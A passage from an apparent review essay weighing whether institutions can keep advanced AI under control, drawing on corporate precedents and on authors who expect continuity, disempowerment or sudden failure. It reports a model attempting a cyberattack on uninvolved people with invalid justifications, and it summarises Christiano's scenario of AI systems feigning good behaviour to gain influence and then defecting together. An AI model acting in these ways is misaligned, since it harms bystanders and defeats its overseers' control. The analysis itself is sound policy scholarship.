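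The problem has already arisen with AI. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a UK AI Security Institute report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that a leading model had attempted a cyberattack on real people who had no part in its assigned test, and that it often justified such conduct with invalid reasons. An agent that wrongly convinces itself that something is allowed is still some way from one that plans against its supervisors, but supervisors have to be able to stop both.

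The corporate precedent is a weak guide to advanced AI because corporations resisted their regulators through people, some of whom revealed what happened. Boeing's staff left minutes, emails and survey answers that investigators could read. Railroad managers feared prison enough to lobby against prison penalties. A group of AI agents may include nobody with a conscience or a career to protect. In one respect, though, AI is easier to investigate, because researchers can put a model back into the same situation hundreds of times and watch what it does, which was impossible with Boeing's managers in 2016.

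### Why some expect institutions to adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for continuity in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, so the word doesn't imply that its effects will be minor. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building products on them, and adopting those products, and they think each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go. They therefore expect the large effects on society to take decades.

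Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that benefits and harms come when someone deploys a system, not when a laboratory develops it. This gives firms, courts and regulators many chances to intervene. Many limits on an AI system's power also lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

The four cases suggest that some existing rules would still apply to more capable systems. An order router would still have to trade within the exchange's price bands, and a credit model would still have to yield reasons for a refusal. Credit scoring took about forty years to spread from shops to mortgages. But Freddie Mac's underwriting software spread within a few years, so adoption can be quick once a powerful buyer wants it.

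The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the claim of slow adoption and the claim that people can control advanced AI without first aligning it, meaning getting it to want what they want. A LessWrong post, *ai is not normal technology*, argues that even if the effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI resembles earlier technologies. That seems right. Both sides could accept a slow start, so it does little to settle the argument.

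In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He and Kapoor would have to show that outside limits hold when AI systems do much of the monitoring and can also search for gaps in those limits. Company lawyers found gaps in most of the limits that legislators set on companies.

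Other scholars reach a similar position by denying that AI models are agents at all. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) calls the usual talk of intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi develop the idea in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), another Knight Institute essay. In their account, a language model connects its users with the people who wrote the text it learned from, as markets and bureaucracies connect people who never meet. They see AI as another stage of a long industrial revolution, which they expect to be messy and hard to predict.

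Farrell and Shalizi's description fits a credit score well, since a score condenses what thousands of earlier borrowers did. It fits less well when a system goes beyond its instructions, though markets also do things nobody intended. They would have to show that a model is still best understood through its source texts after its maker has trained it further by rewarding successful actions.

### Why others doubt it

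Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because of votes and consumer choices, but more because they need people. Firms need workers, and wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century. States need taxpayers, soldiers and educated staff, which gave even unwilling rulers a reason to build schools and widen the vote. If AI does the work, those needs shrink. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens.

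People could lose influence without anyone planning it. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't, and the winners can spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion. People might even grow richer for a while as this happened.

The four cases can't refute this argument, because people were indispensable in all of them. Airlines needed pilots, so a union could threaten a walkout over two-person crews and get a presidential task force. Exchanges needed investors to come back after the 1987 crash. The institutions may have adapted because the people they depended on had bargaining power, rather than because they were good at adapting.

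States that already depend little on their citizens' work would provide a better test of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The obvious candidates are states with large oil revenues, but political scientists disagree about how much oil money weakens democracy. The argument would hold only if that evidence supported it, and if owning shares in AI firms or receiving state payments could not make up for the power people lose as workers.

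Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that hardly anyone resists in such scenarios. In them, every feedback makes matters worse, and no strike or political movement slows the process down. He expects serious conflict, possibly before very advanced AI exists, because people act on what they believe is coming, as depositors do when a rumour ruins a sound bank. The examples of pilots' unions and Montana's voters give him some support. But resistance can also fail, as it did when the CFPB removed the effects test although most public comments opposed the change.

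Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has described a more sudden failure. In his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, some AI systems learn to seek influence and behave well because doing so gains them more of it. During a later crisis, many of them stop cooperating at once, too quickly for people to regain control. He also expects AI to pursue what people can measure instead of what people want, much as Wells Fargo's staff chased sales targets.

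Christiano would have to show that training produces systems that act together against their supervisors, and that this happens before institutions can respond. Institutions' past record makes it fairly easy to believe that they would respond too late. But the four cases offer almost no evidence on whether training would produce such systems, because nothing in those cases could copy itself and coordinate with its copies.

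### Between the two

David Runciman's *The Handover* (2023) treats modern states and corporations as artificial agents that people built centuries ago, and their rise as a first singularity that humanity has lived through. On this view, they are real precedents for advanced AI, but they don't show that people stayed fully in control. Courts and legislatures could discipline companies because the state was a separate and stronger artificial agent. The comparison would be more reassuring if there were evidence that a state can still do this when it relies on the same few AI suppliers as the companies it regulates.

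Caputo also takes a middle position, and claims only to have begun a framework. Researchers could test part of it now by planting known faults in a set of AI decisions, giving reviewers only the stated reasons and the evidence, and counting how many faults they catch. If reviewers did no better than chance, or needed help from another copy of the same model, the comparison with judges and agencies would fail on its most important point.
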